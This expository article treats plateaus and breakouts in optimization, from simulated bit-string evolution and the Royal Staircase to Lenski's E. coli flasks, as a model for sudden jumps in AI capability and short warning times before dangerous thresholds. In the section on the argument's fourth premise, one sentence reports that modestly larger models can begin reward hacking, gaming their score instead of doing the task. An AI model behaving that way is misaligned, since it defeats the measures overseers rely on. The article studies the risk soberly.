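# Plateaus and Breakouts in Optimization as a Model for Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

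## What plateaus and breakouts are, and why they might matter for AI

Optimization improves something through many small changes, selected because they improve a score. Natural selection optimizes organisms, with reproductive success as the score. Training optimizes a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions) that determine how the network behaves, with the size of its errors as the score. In both cases, the score often barely changes for a long time and then improves quickly. If AI capabilities develop through processes like these, dangerous ones might arrive the same way, leaving people little time to react.

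### Landscapes, plateaus and breakouts

The subject's central idea, the landscape, comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright. A landscape assigns a score to every possible genotype, or to every possible setting of a network's weights. Biologists call the score fitness and picture evolution as climbing. Machine learning researchers use loss, a measure of error, as the score, so training goes downhill.

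Whether an evolving population can reach a given state depends on the fitness landscape. The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to turning WORD into GENE one letter at a time, through WORE, GORE and GONE. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, simulated evolution on these words, using how often each word appears in Google's scanned books as its fitness. This blocked the route to GENE. WERE is one letter away from WORE and far more common than any other word in the network, so a population that finds WERE stays there.

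A search can stop improving because it is stuck on a peak or because it is wandering over flat ground. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) simulated a simple case of the second kind in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*. Each of their 250 individuals is a string of 30 bits, divided into three blocks of ten. Fitness is the number of blocks with all ten bits right, so a block with nine right bits adds nothing. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each bit flips with probability 0.005 per generation. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, about 3.14 million have fitness 1, 3,069 have fitness 2, and one has fitness 3.

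In the plotted run, the best fitness is 0 until about generation 20 and 1 until about generation 60. By generation 70 the population has settled at fitness 2, where it stays for a hundred generations. Around generation 170 one individual reaches the perfect string, and by about generation 200 its descendants have taken over. The genotypes keep changing throughout. Mutations in an unfinished block don't lower fitness, so the population drifts across a neutral network, a connected set of genotypes with equal fitness, until it reaches a fitter genotype.

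The hundred generations at fitness 2 are a plateau, a long stretch of optimization in which the measured score barely changes. The thirty or so that follow are a breakout, a rapid rise in the score that ends a plateau and is short compared with it. There is no sharp cutoff for "barely" or "short". Whether a plateau appears can depend on what the score measures. If fitness had counted correct bits, from 0 to 30, each correct flip would have raised the score, and the population could have improved gradually.

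Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, does not wait for lucky mutations. At each step a program works out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\alpha \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is a weight, $U$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Plateaus still appear, for instance near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but moving in some direction lowers the loss.

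Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a sliding sum. Given 16 numbers, the network had to copy the first and then add each neighboring pair, modulo 17. It soon learned to copy the first number. The loss hardly fell between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly to its optimum. During this plateau, the share of the network's attention on the correct pair of numbers was already rising.

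*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a link between the two kinds of optimizer in a simple case. The procedure it studied nudges all the weights of one network at random and keeps the change only if the loss does not rise. As the nudges become very small, this procedure turns into gradient descent plus random noise, with steps of a fixed average length however steep the slope. Because the proof assumes a single network and tiny changes, it does not cover a population of bit-strings, where the smallest possible mutation flips a whole bit.

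### Three time axes

People who argue about jumps in AI progress often change what the horizontal axis of their curves measures without saying so. It may measure training steps within one run, the size of different models (their number of parameters) or the amount of computation used to train them, or calendar time across releases. The word "emergent" makes these easy to confuse because its meaning varies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for new capabilities that come from more parameters, more data or more training steps, while other writers reserve "emergent ability" for an ability on which smaller models perform near chance and larger ones well above it.

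An invented example shows what the switch can hide. Suppose that a network either has a certain skill, and scores 100, or lacks it, and scores 0. In a run of 100,000 steps, a network that acquires the skill goes from 0 to 100 within a few hundred steps, at a moment that depends on its random starting weights. Networks with more compute tend to get there sooner. A developer trains ten at each of three levels:

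| Training compute | Networks with the skill at the end | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| 10 units | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| 100 units | 9 of 10 | 90 |

Plotted against training steps, the score of every successful network jumps. Plotted against compute, the average score rises steadily through 50, though none of the thirty networks scores 50. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, so the expected score of the newest network rises gradually over that period. But if a developer trains only one network at each compute level, the public will see a score of 0 and then, at some later release that depends partly on luck, a score of 100.

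Real networks behave much like this. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training, with ten random starts per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs learned it. This variation also affects plots of performance against model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, on the same task, some random seeds give a sudden jump and others a smooth rise.

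Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every doubling of compute, and a developer releases nothing for two years while its compute grows 25-fold. Its next release will score 46 points higher than its last, though no training run contained a jump. Analysts therefore have to decide how to treat the days between releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analyzes one version of the data that carries the best score forward until the next record, so progress appears in steps, and another that interpolates between record-setting models, so progress appears gradual. The main conclusions held in both.

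Some breaks remain when scores are plotted against general capability instead of release date. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about research experiments with that of human experts, fitted separate trends before and after each possible break point. The best-fitting break was in December 2025 when scores were plotted against release date, and at GPT-5.2, released that month, when they were plotted against general capability. A sudden rise in general capability therefore cannot fully explain the break.

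### Discontinuity and acceleration

Progress can beat expectations through a jump in level or a lasting increase in speed. The research group AI Impacts, which has collected historical cases of sudden technological progress, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology at 600 units that improves by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the 5 years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those above 100 years large.

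An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, supplies realistic slopes: Epoch AI finds that its frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Starting from 130, here are three hypothetical futures:

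| Year | Old trend (6 a year) | One jump of 12 points at year 1 | Acceleration to 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 136 | 148 | 144 |
| 2 | 142 | 154 | 158 |
| 3 | 148 | 160 | 172 |

The jump equals two years of progress at the earlier rate, and its lead over the old trend stays at two years. The acceleration looks smaller at first but is ahead of the jump by year 2. Its lead over the old trend grows without limit, so an analyst who never updated the trend would report an ever larger discontinuity when progress had only become faster. AI Impacts handles this by starting a new trend after two surprising points in a row.

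A sudden jump and a faster trend can happen together. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the Fairey Delta 2 advanced the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress at once in 1956, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Epoch AI likewise describes the arrival of reasoning models as a one-off gain plus a trend two to three times as steep, on three of the four measures it tried.

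Breakouts and discontinuities are easy to confuse, but the bit-strings show that they differ. The best fitness rose from 1 to 2 in about 40 generations, and the next point took about 110. By the AI Impacts method, this final breakout came about 70 generations late compared with the earlier rate of progress. It ended a plateau abruptly but was not a discontinuity, because the method does not count stasis followed by catching up. The method has the opposite problem with a skill that has never risen above zero. The earlier rate of progress is also zero, so any gain equals infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside.

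Writers who apply the evolutionary picture to AI do not always distinguish an acceleration from a breakout after a plateau. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) borrows its title from the paleontologists' term for long stasis broken by bursts of change. One of its main examples is the ECI frontier, which it reports rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 16 a year afterwards. That is an acceleration, because the frontier was already rising before April 2024.

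### The argument from plateaus to sudden danger

The worry that opened this section has several moving parts, and they can fail separately. What follows is a reconstruction, put together from pieces that different authors supply:

1. Optimizers commonly show plateaus and breakouts.
2. AI capabilities come from such optimizers.
3. The jumps survive averaging over many skills, training runs and developers.
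4. The capabilities that jump include dangerous ones.

Conclusion: dangerous capabilities may arrive with little warning.

The first premise is about how often the pattern occurs, so a few striking runs cannot settle it. The second premise needs more support than the fact that gradient descent trains the networks, because developers also choose the data, the tools and when to release, and each choice shapes the curve that outsiders see.

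The third premise shifts the argument from steps within a training run to calendar time. If a hundred skills each jump at a different moment, their combined progress is close to a straight line. But this averaging doesn't reduce the risk if a danger depends on one last skill, without which the others aren't enough. Much therefore depends on whether a given danger requires a single missing skill or a broad mix of abilities.

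For the fourth premise, Nanda and colleagues offer an example of the kind of evidence that would count. They cite a finding that as little as 30% more parameters can bring on reward hacking, in which a system games its score instead of doing the task. (The axis there is model size.)

This conclusion is tentative, and it is still disputed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments it reviews convincing enough to put the probability of a large discontinuity above the very low base rate for technologies in general, but it leaves the question open.

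"Little warning" means a short warning time, which is the time from the first evaluation that raises an alert to the moment a model reaches the capability threshold. That threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Warning time matters because it limits what people can do before the model reaches the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Waiting becomes riskier as warning time gets shorter.

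Suppose the score in the table tracks a dangerous capability, an alert goes off at 140, the threshold is 150, and testing is continuous. The warning time is then 20 months if the old trend continues and between eight and nine months with the acceleration. With the jump, it is only four months, because the first model to set off the alert already scores 148. If the jump had been 14 points instead of 12, that model would have reached the threshold as it set off the alert, and the warning time would have been zero. If the developer had also waited a month after training to test the model, the warning time would have been minus one month.

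## Neutral networks in simulated evolution

In the opening example, the bit-strings' fitness stayed the same while their genotypes kept changing. The idea that genes can change a great deal without affecting fitness goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who worked out in the 1960s how such changes spread by chance. According to Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, Kimura argued that most genetic variation in evolution is neutral, meaning that natural selection neither favors nor opposes it.

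An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters, and it folds as some of the letters pair with each other. In the 1990s, Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues used computers to study which sequences fold into which shapes. Many sequences share one shape, and single mutations connect many of these sequences to each other. If fitness depends only on shape, a connected set of sequences with the same shape is a neutral network. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (2019) describes simulated RNA populations that behave like the bit-strings. As a population drifts, its genetic variety grows while the shape stays the same, then collapses when the descendants of a fitter sequence take over.

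### The Royal Staircase

RNA landscapes are too complicated for exact predictions of how long a plateau will last. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) therefore defines a simpler landscape, the Royal Staircase. Each genotype is a string of $N$ blocks with $K$ bits each, and a block is complete when all its bits are 1. Fitness is one plus the number of complete blocks, counted from the left up to the first incomplete one. Unlike in the opening example, the order matters, because a complete fifth block adds nothing until the four before it are complete. In each generation, the program makes $M$ copies of the current strings, choosing parents in proportion to their fitness, and then flips every bit with probability $q$.

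In a sequel with the same main title, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran this simulation with eight blocks of eight bits, 200 strings and a mutation rate of 0.005. Their formulas can be used to calculate what happens during a single stasis period, such as the one in which the best strings have fitness 4. In these strings, the first three blocks are complete, the fourth is not, and the other four don't affect fitness yet.

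About 11 percent of copies lose a bit in one of the three complete blocks and drop to a lower fitness. Selection makes up for this loss because a string with fitness 4 leaves 1.13 copies on average, of which almost exactly one is undamaged. The population therefore settles at about 146 of the 200 strings with fitness 4 and an average fitness of about 3.55. Less fit strings leave too few copies for their lineages to last, so nearly every string has an ancestor with fitness 4 no more than nine generations back.

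Nothing holds the fourth block in place, however. Its bits flip at random, and the best strings drift over a neutral network that contains all 255 wrong versions of the block. The one right version is a portal, a place where the neutral network connects to another with higher fitness. If the unfinished block is equally likely to be in any of its wrong versions, the chance that a copy completes it is

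$$P_a = \frac{1-(1-q)^K}{2^K-1}$$

The numerator is the chance that at least one bit in the block flips, about 4 percent here. The denominator counts the versions the block could change into, only one of which is right. The chance that a given copy completes the block is therefore about 1 in 6,500. With 146 strings to copy from, some copy completes the fourth block about once every 44 generations.

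Most of these discoveries die out. The new string has fitness 5 and leaves about 1.4 copies on average, but the number varies by chance and may be zero. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's approximation puts its chance of spreading at about 33 percent. A lasting discovery therefore occurs once every 134 generations on average. The share of fitness-5 strings then grows, initially by about 20 percent per generation. The takeover lasts about 58 generations, and average fitness settles at 4.26.

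Block length has by far the largest effect on the waiting time. A random 8-bit block is right once in 256 times, and a random 16-bit block once in 65,536. The formula gives these waits for 200 strings that all start at fitness 1, with the same mutation rate:

| Bits per block | Chance that a random block is right | Average wait for the first complete block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 4 generations |
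| 8 | 1 in 256 | 32 generations |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 351 generations |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | about 4,250 generations |

Adding four bits to a block makes the correct block 16 times rarer but multiplies the wait by only 9 to 12, because a longer block also mutates more often.

### Fitness barriers and entropy barriers

The word population that settled on WERE faced a different obstacle, because to move on it had to pass through rarer and therefore less fit words. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) call this a fitness barrier, and they call the obstacle facing strings on the Royal Staircase an entropy barrier. No step toward the portal lowers a string's fitness, but the portal is rare and the neutral network is large.

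To compare the two, they built a landscape with one peak of fitness $\sigma$, a portal $w$ mutations away from it, and fitness 1 everywhere else. Here $\sigma$ is the height of the barrier and $w$ its width. The population starts on the peak, and the clock stops when any string reaches the portal. For a fitness barrier, the average time scales as

$$t \propto \frac{1}{w!\,Mq}\left(\frac{\ln \sigma}{q}\right)^{w-1}$$

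We can derive the formula by following a single mutant and its descendants. A string that leaves the peak for the valley has fewer offspring than its competitors on the peak, so its line dies out after roughly $1/\ln\sigma$ generations. In that time, a particular bit flips with probability about $q/\ln\sigma$. After the mutation that took it off the peak, the line needs $w-1$ more to cross the valley, so its chance of crossing is roughly $(q/\ln\sigma)^{w-1}$. The factor $w!$ appears because the mutations can happen in any order.

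Suppose strings on the peak are twice as fit as those in the valley, and the mutation rate is 0.005. Widening the barrier from two mutations to three makes the wait about 46 times longer. If the width stays at two, making the peak four times as fit as the valley only doubles the wait. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's simulations, the barrier's height mattered even less than this formula implies, and at a width of two it hardly mattered. Even an infinitely high barrier has a finite crossing time, because a single copy can undergo all $w$ mutations at once.

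This contradicts a common analogy with physics. When random shaking pushes a particle over an energy barrier, the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height, and earlier models of evolution applied this result to whole populations. But a population doesn't need to cross a valley as a whole. One mutation can drop one string to any depth, and the hard part is keeping its descendants from dying out in the valley while fitter strings outbreed them. *A general multi-scale description of metastable adaptive motion across fitness valleys* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a much broader class of landscapes, in which several paths may cross a valley. The length of the shortest path determines the time scale.

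For an entropy barrier, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield give only an order-of-magnitude estimate:

$$\tau \approx \frac{2^L}{M L q}$$

This is the number of possible strings of length $L$ divided by the number of mutations per generation in the population. With 250 strings of ten bits and a mutation rate of 0.005, it comes to 82 generations. The simulated averages ranged from about 25 generations, when the population started two mutations from the portal, to about 227 when it started four away.

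They also compared the two barriers directly by adding ditches to the Royal Staircase, so that each step up required crossing a two-bit-wide drop in fitness. With ten blocks of five bits, the ditches made stasis periods 50 to 250 times longer. Without ditches, the blocks had to be 12 bits long to cause similar waits. A 12-bit block has 128 times as many possible settings as a five-bit block, so a drifting population can search about 128 times as many neutral variants in the time it takes to cross a two-bit ditch. A population on a plateau will most likely leave it along a neutral path if there is one, and otherwise across the narrowest valley, even if that valley is deep.

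### How typical is stasis?

The Royal Staircase shows how plateaus can arise but not how often they do, because van Nimwegen and Crutchfield chose it for its plateaus. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general argument. Its model has a large population of constant size $N$, any number of genetic types with different fitness, and rare mutations that turn one type into another. Individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their fitness, and each birth replaces a randomly chosen individual.

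A population that consists of one type sits at a saddle point. If a few less fit mutants appear, selection removes them and the population returns to where it was. If a fitter mutant appears and survives its first generations, the population moves away along a nearly fixed path until the new type has taken over. It is then at another saddle point. (These saddle points lie in the space of possible population mixtures. The paper argues separately, partly from results on random landscapes, that fitness landscapes also contain far more saddle points than peaks.)

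Two time scales determine whether this looks like stasis. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of each possible mutation, $k$ the number of beneficial mutations available, and $s$ the fitness advantage of the new type:

$$\text{wait for a beneficial mutation} \sim \frac{1}{k\lambda N} \qquad\qquad \text{takeover} \sim \frac{\ln N}{s}$$

For example, suppose $N = 100{,}000$, $k = 100$, $\lambda = 10^{-12}$ and $s = 0.1$, and each individual reproduces about once per unit of time. The wait is then about 100,000 units and the takeover about 115. A graph of the population's fitness over a million units would show flat stretches separated by jumps that look vertical. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that large populations evolve by punctuated equilibrium by default when mutations are rare.

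The result depends on two conditions. Harmful mutations must be rare enough that they don't accumulate during a takeover, which requires $\lambda L \ll s/\ln N$, where $L$ is the number of harmful mutations available. Beneficial mutations must be rarer still, so that a new one seldom appears before the last has taken over, which requires $k\lambda N \ll s/\ln N$. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude from these conditions that harmful mutations should outnumber beneficial ones by at least a factor of $N$. For an animal population of 100,000, this allows up to about 1,000 beneficial mutations, which they consider realistic for a well-adapted species.

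The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that improvements are scarce. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) describes a closely related regime, "strong selection, weak mutation", as an approximation behind many theoretical results. But Bakhtin and colleagues list cases where the scarcity assumption probably fails, including advanced cancers, microbes under stress that raises their mutation rate, and the earliest replicating molecules. If a large share of mutations is beneficial, rapid transitions follow one another without stasis. Improvements can also become scarcer as a population adapts. A population that needs ten particular mutations, in any order, to reach a peak waits on average ten times as long for the last as for the first.

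This supports the AI argument's premise that optimizers commonly plateau, but only for optimizers in which improvements are scarce and spread quickly once found. The theorem does not cover gradient descent, which has no population.

### Memoryless breakouts

Suppose that a breakout has the same probability $h$ in every generation, whatever happened before. The population is still waiting after $t$ generations only if no breakout occurred in any of them. If $T$ is the waiting time,

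$$P(T>t) = (1-h)^t \approx e^{-ht}$$

where the approximation holds for small $h$. Adding up these probabilities for every $t$ from zero upward gives the average wait:

$$E[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-h)^t = \frac{1}{h}$$

Now suppose that the population has already waited $r$ generations. The probability that it waits at least $t$ more is

$$P(T>r+t \mid T>r) = \frac{(1-h)^{r+t}}{(1-h)^r} = (1-h)^t$$

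The result does not depend on $r$, the time already waited, so this is a memoryless breakout. A population that has stood still for 500 generations has the same chance of breaking out within a given number of further generations as one that has just arrived on the plateau.

In the stasis period at fitness 4, $h$ is about 1/134. Half of such periods would end within 93 generations and a tenth within 14, while a tenth would last more than 300. For a single memoryless wait, the standard deviation is about as large as the average. The time to climb the whole staircase varies less relative to its average, because long and short waits partly cancel. Across 500 runs with these settings, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found that the standard deviation of this total time was 40 percent of its average.

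Average fitness gives no forewarning of such a breakout. When the best strings have fitness $n$, the formula for the average is

$$f_n = n(1-q)^{(n-1)K}$$

The expected average depends on the number of complete blocks and the rate at which mutations damage them, but not on the unfinished block. It is 3.55 both a hundred generations before the breakout and one generation before it, so measuring the average more precisely would not help predict the breakout.

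The odds of a breakout can be calculated, though. Anyone who knows the block length, mutation rate and population size can work out that the chance of one beginning in the next ten generations is about 7 percent. That chance stays the same throughout the plateau, and watching the score would not improve the forecast.

An observer who doesn't know $h$, however, can learn about it from the wait. Suppose $h$ is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. At the start, the expected wait is 505 generations. After 50 generations without a breakout, the faster rate is very unlikely and the expected further wait is about 995 generations, though a breakout could still come in the next one. So a long plateau can be a reason to expect a longer remaining wait, even though each of the two possible processes is memoryless.

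A memoryless breakout is close to the worst case for warning time, because a flat score looks the same whether the jump is near or far. But a flat score alone doesn't show that a breakout is memoryless. In Gopalani and Hu's network, attention shifted while the score stayed flat.

### When the discovery rate is not constant

The constant rate on the Royal Staircase is an average over strings with very different chances of completing the block. A string with seven of the eight bits right has about a 1 in 207 chance of completing it when the program copies the string, compared with an average of 1 in 6,500. About 98 percent of completions come from strings like this, so looking at the genotypes would improve a forecast somewhat. But selection does not preserve these strings, so their number goes up and down by chance instead of building toward a breakout.

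Drift also takes time to produce strings that are close to completing the next block. After a takeover, nearly all strings descend from one founder and begin with the same version of that block. If four of its bits are wrong, the block is almost impossible to complete until some descendants have drifted closer, and at a mutation rate of 0.005 a given bit flips only once in 200 generations on average. The discovery rate then starts near zero and rises, so the plateau's age gives some information about when the next jump will come.

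The simple formula is too optimistic. Added up over all eight stasis periods, it gives about 1,300 generations of waiting, and the takeovers add roughly 400, but the average in the 500 runs was about 2,650. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield point out that their theory treats the best strings as genetically independent apart from their complete blocks, which is not true of real populations. This probably helps to explain the gap. Wilke's *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* notes that a population moves as a cluster even on a completely flat landscape, so some of the extra searching by a larger population is duplicated. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's simulations of entropy barriers, doubling the population cut the wait by about 40 percent instead of half. Doubling the mutation rate cut it by about 60 percent, because the strings moved faster and clustered less.

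With enough strings, plateaus disappear. If the population is at least as large as the number of possible genotypes, the best string is probably present at the start, and average fitness rises smoothly as its descendants multiply. For the 64-bit staircase, this would take about $10^{19}$ strings. Wilke's simulations show that plateaus can also disappear when moving between neutral networks takes one fewer mutation. In his landscape, every genotype has fitness 0 or 1, but average fitness can still rise because fewer mutations are lethal on some networks than on others. With 10,000 sequences and an error rate of 1 percent per bit, the population moved between networks in clear jumps when the crossing required three simultaneous mutations, but went straight to the best network when it required two.

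The difference comes from how often the right combination occurs. Two particular bits flip together about once in 10,000 copies, which is roughly once per generation in a population of this size. Three particular bits flip together about once in a million copies, or once per hundred generations. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the landscape. With a hundred times more attempts, the steps could become a slope.

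Small populations have the opposite problem. If only a few strings have the highest fitness, chance can remove them all, and the population falls back a level. In one of van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's runs, with 100 strings and ten blocks of five bits, the best fitness varied between 8, 9 and 10 before it reached the maximum of 11 around generation 1,640. The population soon lost the perfect string. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield had chosen these settings to reach the maximum with the fewest fitness evaluations. Fast search tended to happen close to the point where the highest fitness levels became unstable.

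Because innovations are often lost, the best score in each generation can also give a warning that the average does not. At fitness 4, a string with fitness 5 appears about every 44 generations, and two out of three such strings leave no lasting descendants. These lost strings barely change the average, but each causes a brief spike in the best score, which shows that the next level is within reach. If a new string does survive, its descendants take about 16 generations at 20 percent growth to make up a tenth of the population.

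## Steps and smooth curves in Lenski's bacteria

Bakhtin and colleagues used "punctuated equilibrium" for jumps within a single population, but the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term in 1972 for a pattern across species. They argued that most species in the fossil record barely change shape for millions of years, and that most change happens in short bursts when a small population splits off and becomes a new species. A population can improve in steps without splitting, so steps in one population neither confirm nor refute their claim.

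A change that looks sudden in the fossil record can also have taken thousands of years, because a thin layer of rock can take that long to form. Suppose a species doubles in length over 50,000 years and then stays the same for five million. Its length increases by about 0.0014 percent a year during the first period, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but in the rock the change looks like a jump. This is the main objection to treating fossils as evidence of abrupt change, and Eldredge and Gould accepted that their bursts could last tens of thousands of years.

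### Twelve flasks

Researchers can sample bacteria at much shorter intervals. In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put a single genotype of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks of glucose solution. Every day since then, someone in his laboratory has moved 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, then run out of glucose and starve until the next transfer. Initially, each flask held about 500 million cells at its daily peak. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

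Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Researchers can later thaw the cells and make them compete with their descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so a population with a fitness of 1.1 doubles 1.1 times while the ancestor doubles once. Because the cells reproduce asexually and each population began with no genetic variation, every improvement depends on a new mutation.

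### How sampling hides steps

Lenski and Travisano (1995), in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, studied the first 10,000 generations of the bacteria. In one population, fitness and average cell size rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and then almost leveled off. A smooth curve fit the fitness measurements, taken every 500 generations, reasonably well. They then measured fitness every 100 generations over the first 2,000 generations of the same population, repeating each measurement ten times instead of three. A line that was flat except for three abrupt steps gave an excellent fit to these data.

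Each step occurs when a fitter mutant takes over the population, as on the Royal Staircase. Suppose a mutant has a fitness of 1.1 relative to the rest of the population, so that it gains a tenth of a doubling per generation. It needs about 200 generations to grow from one cell in ten million to a tenth of the population, and average fitness barely changes during that time. It then goes from 10 to 90 percent in only about 63 generations. Measurements 100 generations apart show a flat stretch and then a step. If the measurements are 500 generations apart, the whole rise usually falls between two points. With three such rises in 2,000 generations, most of these longer intervals include a gain, so a line through the points slopes steadily upward.

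Elena, Cooper and Lenski reported the same pattern for cell size in 1996, in one population that they followed for 3,000 generations. They called it a case of punctuated evolution. According to *Microbes Hint at a Mechanism Behind Punctuated Evolution*, paleontologists cautioned that a single asexual population might offer little evidence about how new species arise. This criticism is fair, for the reason given above. Scientific American reported that other critics said the experimenters had sampled too often, and that less frequent samples would have shown gradual growth. They were right about the graph, but the frequent sampling did not create the steps, because one genotype did replace another within a short time.

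Infrequent sampling thus has opposite effects on bacteria and fossils. It hides steps in the flasks but makes slow change look abrupt in rock. The difference depends on how the sampling interval compares with two other lengths of time: how long each change lasts, and how far apart the changes are. When samples are further apart than the changes, many steps merge into a slope. When samples are closer together than the changes but further apart than a single change lasts, even a gradual change looks like a jump. (The intervals at which developers test AI models raise the same problem.)

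### A curve without a ceiling

On average, the twelve populations gained 0.108 in fitness per thousand generations between generations 1,000 and 2,000, but only 0.008 per thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. Lenski and Travisano described this slowdown with a hyperbola:

$$w(t) = 1 + \frac{a\,t}{b + t}$$

Here $w$ is fitness, $t$ is time in generations, and $1+a$ is a ceiling that fitness approaches but never reaches. Average fitness was 1.48 at generation 10,000. That value and the rate of improvement near that point imply a ceiling of about 1.53. Lenski and Travisano concluded that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted to their flasks.

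In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski showed that the bacteria had not reached a limit. They used data from 50,000 generations and compared the hyperbola with a power law:

$$w(t) = (1 + b\,t)^a$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ from those in the hyperbola. This curve also flattens, but it has no ceiling. Once $t$ is large, each doubling of $t$ multiplies fitness by the same factor, $2^a$. The power law fit significantly better than the hyperbola. By generation 50,000, average fitness was about 1.7. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, repeated the comparison with data from another 10,000 generations, and the power law again fit better. According to The LTEE, the experiment's website, fitness may keep rising indefinitely, though ever more slowly.

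The smooth curve and the steps are compatible because the curve averages twelve populations that take their steps at different times. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a flattening fitness curve alone is hardly enough to distinguish between competing models of how mutations combine, including models in which mutations don't directly affect one another.

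### One population starts eating citrate

The flasks have always contained a second possible food, citrate. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) explains that the solution contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. The recipe dates from around 1950, when a researcher added citrate because it made penicillin kill bacteria faster. Citrate also keeps iron dissolved so the cells can absorb it. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell, but it can't bring citrate in as food when oxygen is present. It has a gene, *citT*, for a suitable transport protein, but the gene is normally switched off when oxygen is present.

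On January 25, 2003, Tim Cooper noticed during the daily transfer that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every previous case, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The culture turned cloudy again in April. None of the colonies tested from April 8 could grow on citrate, but at least 70 percent of those from each later day could. By April 13, the flask was about ten times as cloudy as its neighbors. Genetic markers confirmed that the cells belonged to the original population.

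This breakout had started much earlier. When Blount tested older frozen samples, he found that a few cells had been growing weakly on citrate since just before generation 31,500. The flask turned cloudy about 1,500 generations later, which is more than seven months of daily transfers. The laboratory checked for cloudiness every day, but the early citrate users were too few and grew too slowly to affect it. A regular test for growth on citrate alone might have found them months earlier.

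Lenski's group divides the evolution of citrate use into three stages:

- **Potentiation:** earlier mutations make the new ability easier to evolve.
- **Actualization:** the ability first appears, in a weak form. A stretch of DNA was copied, and the extra copy of *citT* ended up next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.
- **Refinement:** further mutations strengthen the ability. The cells gained more copies of the new arrangement. Another mutation helped them recover succinate, a nutrient that the transport protein pushes out of the cell whenever it brings citrate in.

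The second and third stages are visible in the DNA and in how the cells grow. Potentiation was harder to establish, because a mutation can make a later change more likely without having any obvious effect of its own.

### Replaying evolution

The long wait had two possible explanations. Citrate use may have required one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, in which case the ancestor would have been as likely to evolve it as its descendants 30,000 generations later. Or earlier mutations may have raised the odds, making later cells more likely to succeed.

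The frozen samples made it possible to test this. Gould had imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether it would turn out the same way, but *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) recounts that he thought nobody could ever do the experiment. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski did it on a small scale, restarting the population from cells frozen at a dozen points in its history, including the ancestor, and published the results in 2008.

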